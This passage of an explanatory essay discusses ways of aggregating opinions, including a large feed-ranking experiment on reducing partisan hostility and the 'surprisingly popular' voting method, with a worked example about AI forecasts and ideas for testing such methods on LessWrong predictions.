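Platforms can also use bridging to reorder a whole feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. On its own, it had no statistically significant effect on hostility between the parties. When the results for all five were pooled, the alternatives reduced hostility by 0.027 standard deviations, which is tiny. None significantly improved people's knowledge of the news. The knowledge result matters most here, because reducing hostility doesn't necessarily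 make people better informed.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

The *surprisingly popular* method is meant to find the correct answer even when most people get it wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of other people will give each answer. The method then picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains the method with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes and expect others to do the same. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but many of them expect others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group expected.

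The same could happen with a question about AI. Suppose someone asks 100 people whether AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The right answer is yes, but only 35 people say so. They follow the subject and know that many others don't, so on average they predict that 30% will say yes. The other 65 predict 10%. The group's average prediction is

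$$0.35 \times 30\% + 0.65 \times 10\% = 17\%$$

"Yes" got 35%, about twice the expected share, while "no" got 65%, below the expected 83%. The method therefore picks "yes", although a majority vote would have picked "no".

Drazen Prelec and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2017, found that it made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting on questions with known answers. Forecasts are harder because there may be no informed minority. The method can also select a false belief if people underestimate how common that belief is. The surveys of attitudes described earlier suggest that people underestimate how positive others are about AI. If 50% of a group expected AI to benefit them, but the group had guessed that only 35% did, the method would pick the optimistic answer whether or not it was right.

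A forum would also have to collect predictions before showing any scores, because people who can see the scores don't need to predict how popular an answer is. The method takes even more work when people rank several options. Five AI risks can be ranked in 120 ways, and a direct version of the method would ask each person to predict how common each ranking will be.

### Use on claims about AI

Few of these designs have a track record on AI predictions. Metaculus hides early forecasts on AI questions, as on others, and LessWrong users use the two votes on arguments about AI every day. Community Notes can appear under X posts about AI, but no published study seems to report separately how well they work on AI claims. The surprisingly popular method seems to be untested on such claims.

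As a first test, researchers could search LessWrong comments since 2022 for dated predictions about AI that have already come true or failed, then check whether the quality score or the agreement score better predicted which came true. They would need to use scores from before each outcome was known, because readers may go back and upvote a prediction that came true.
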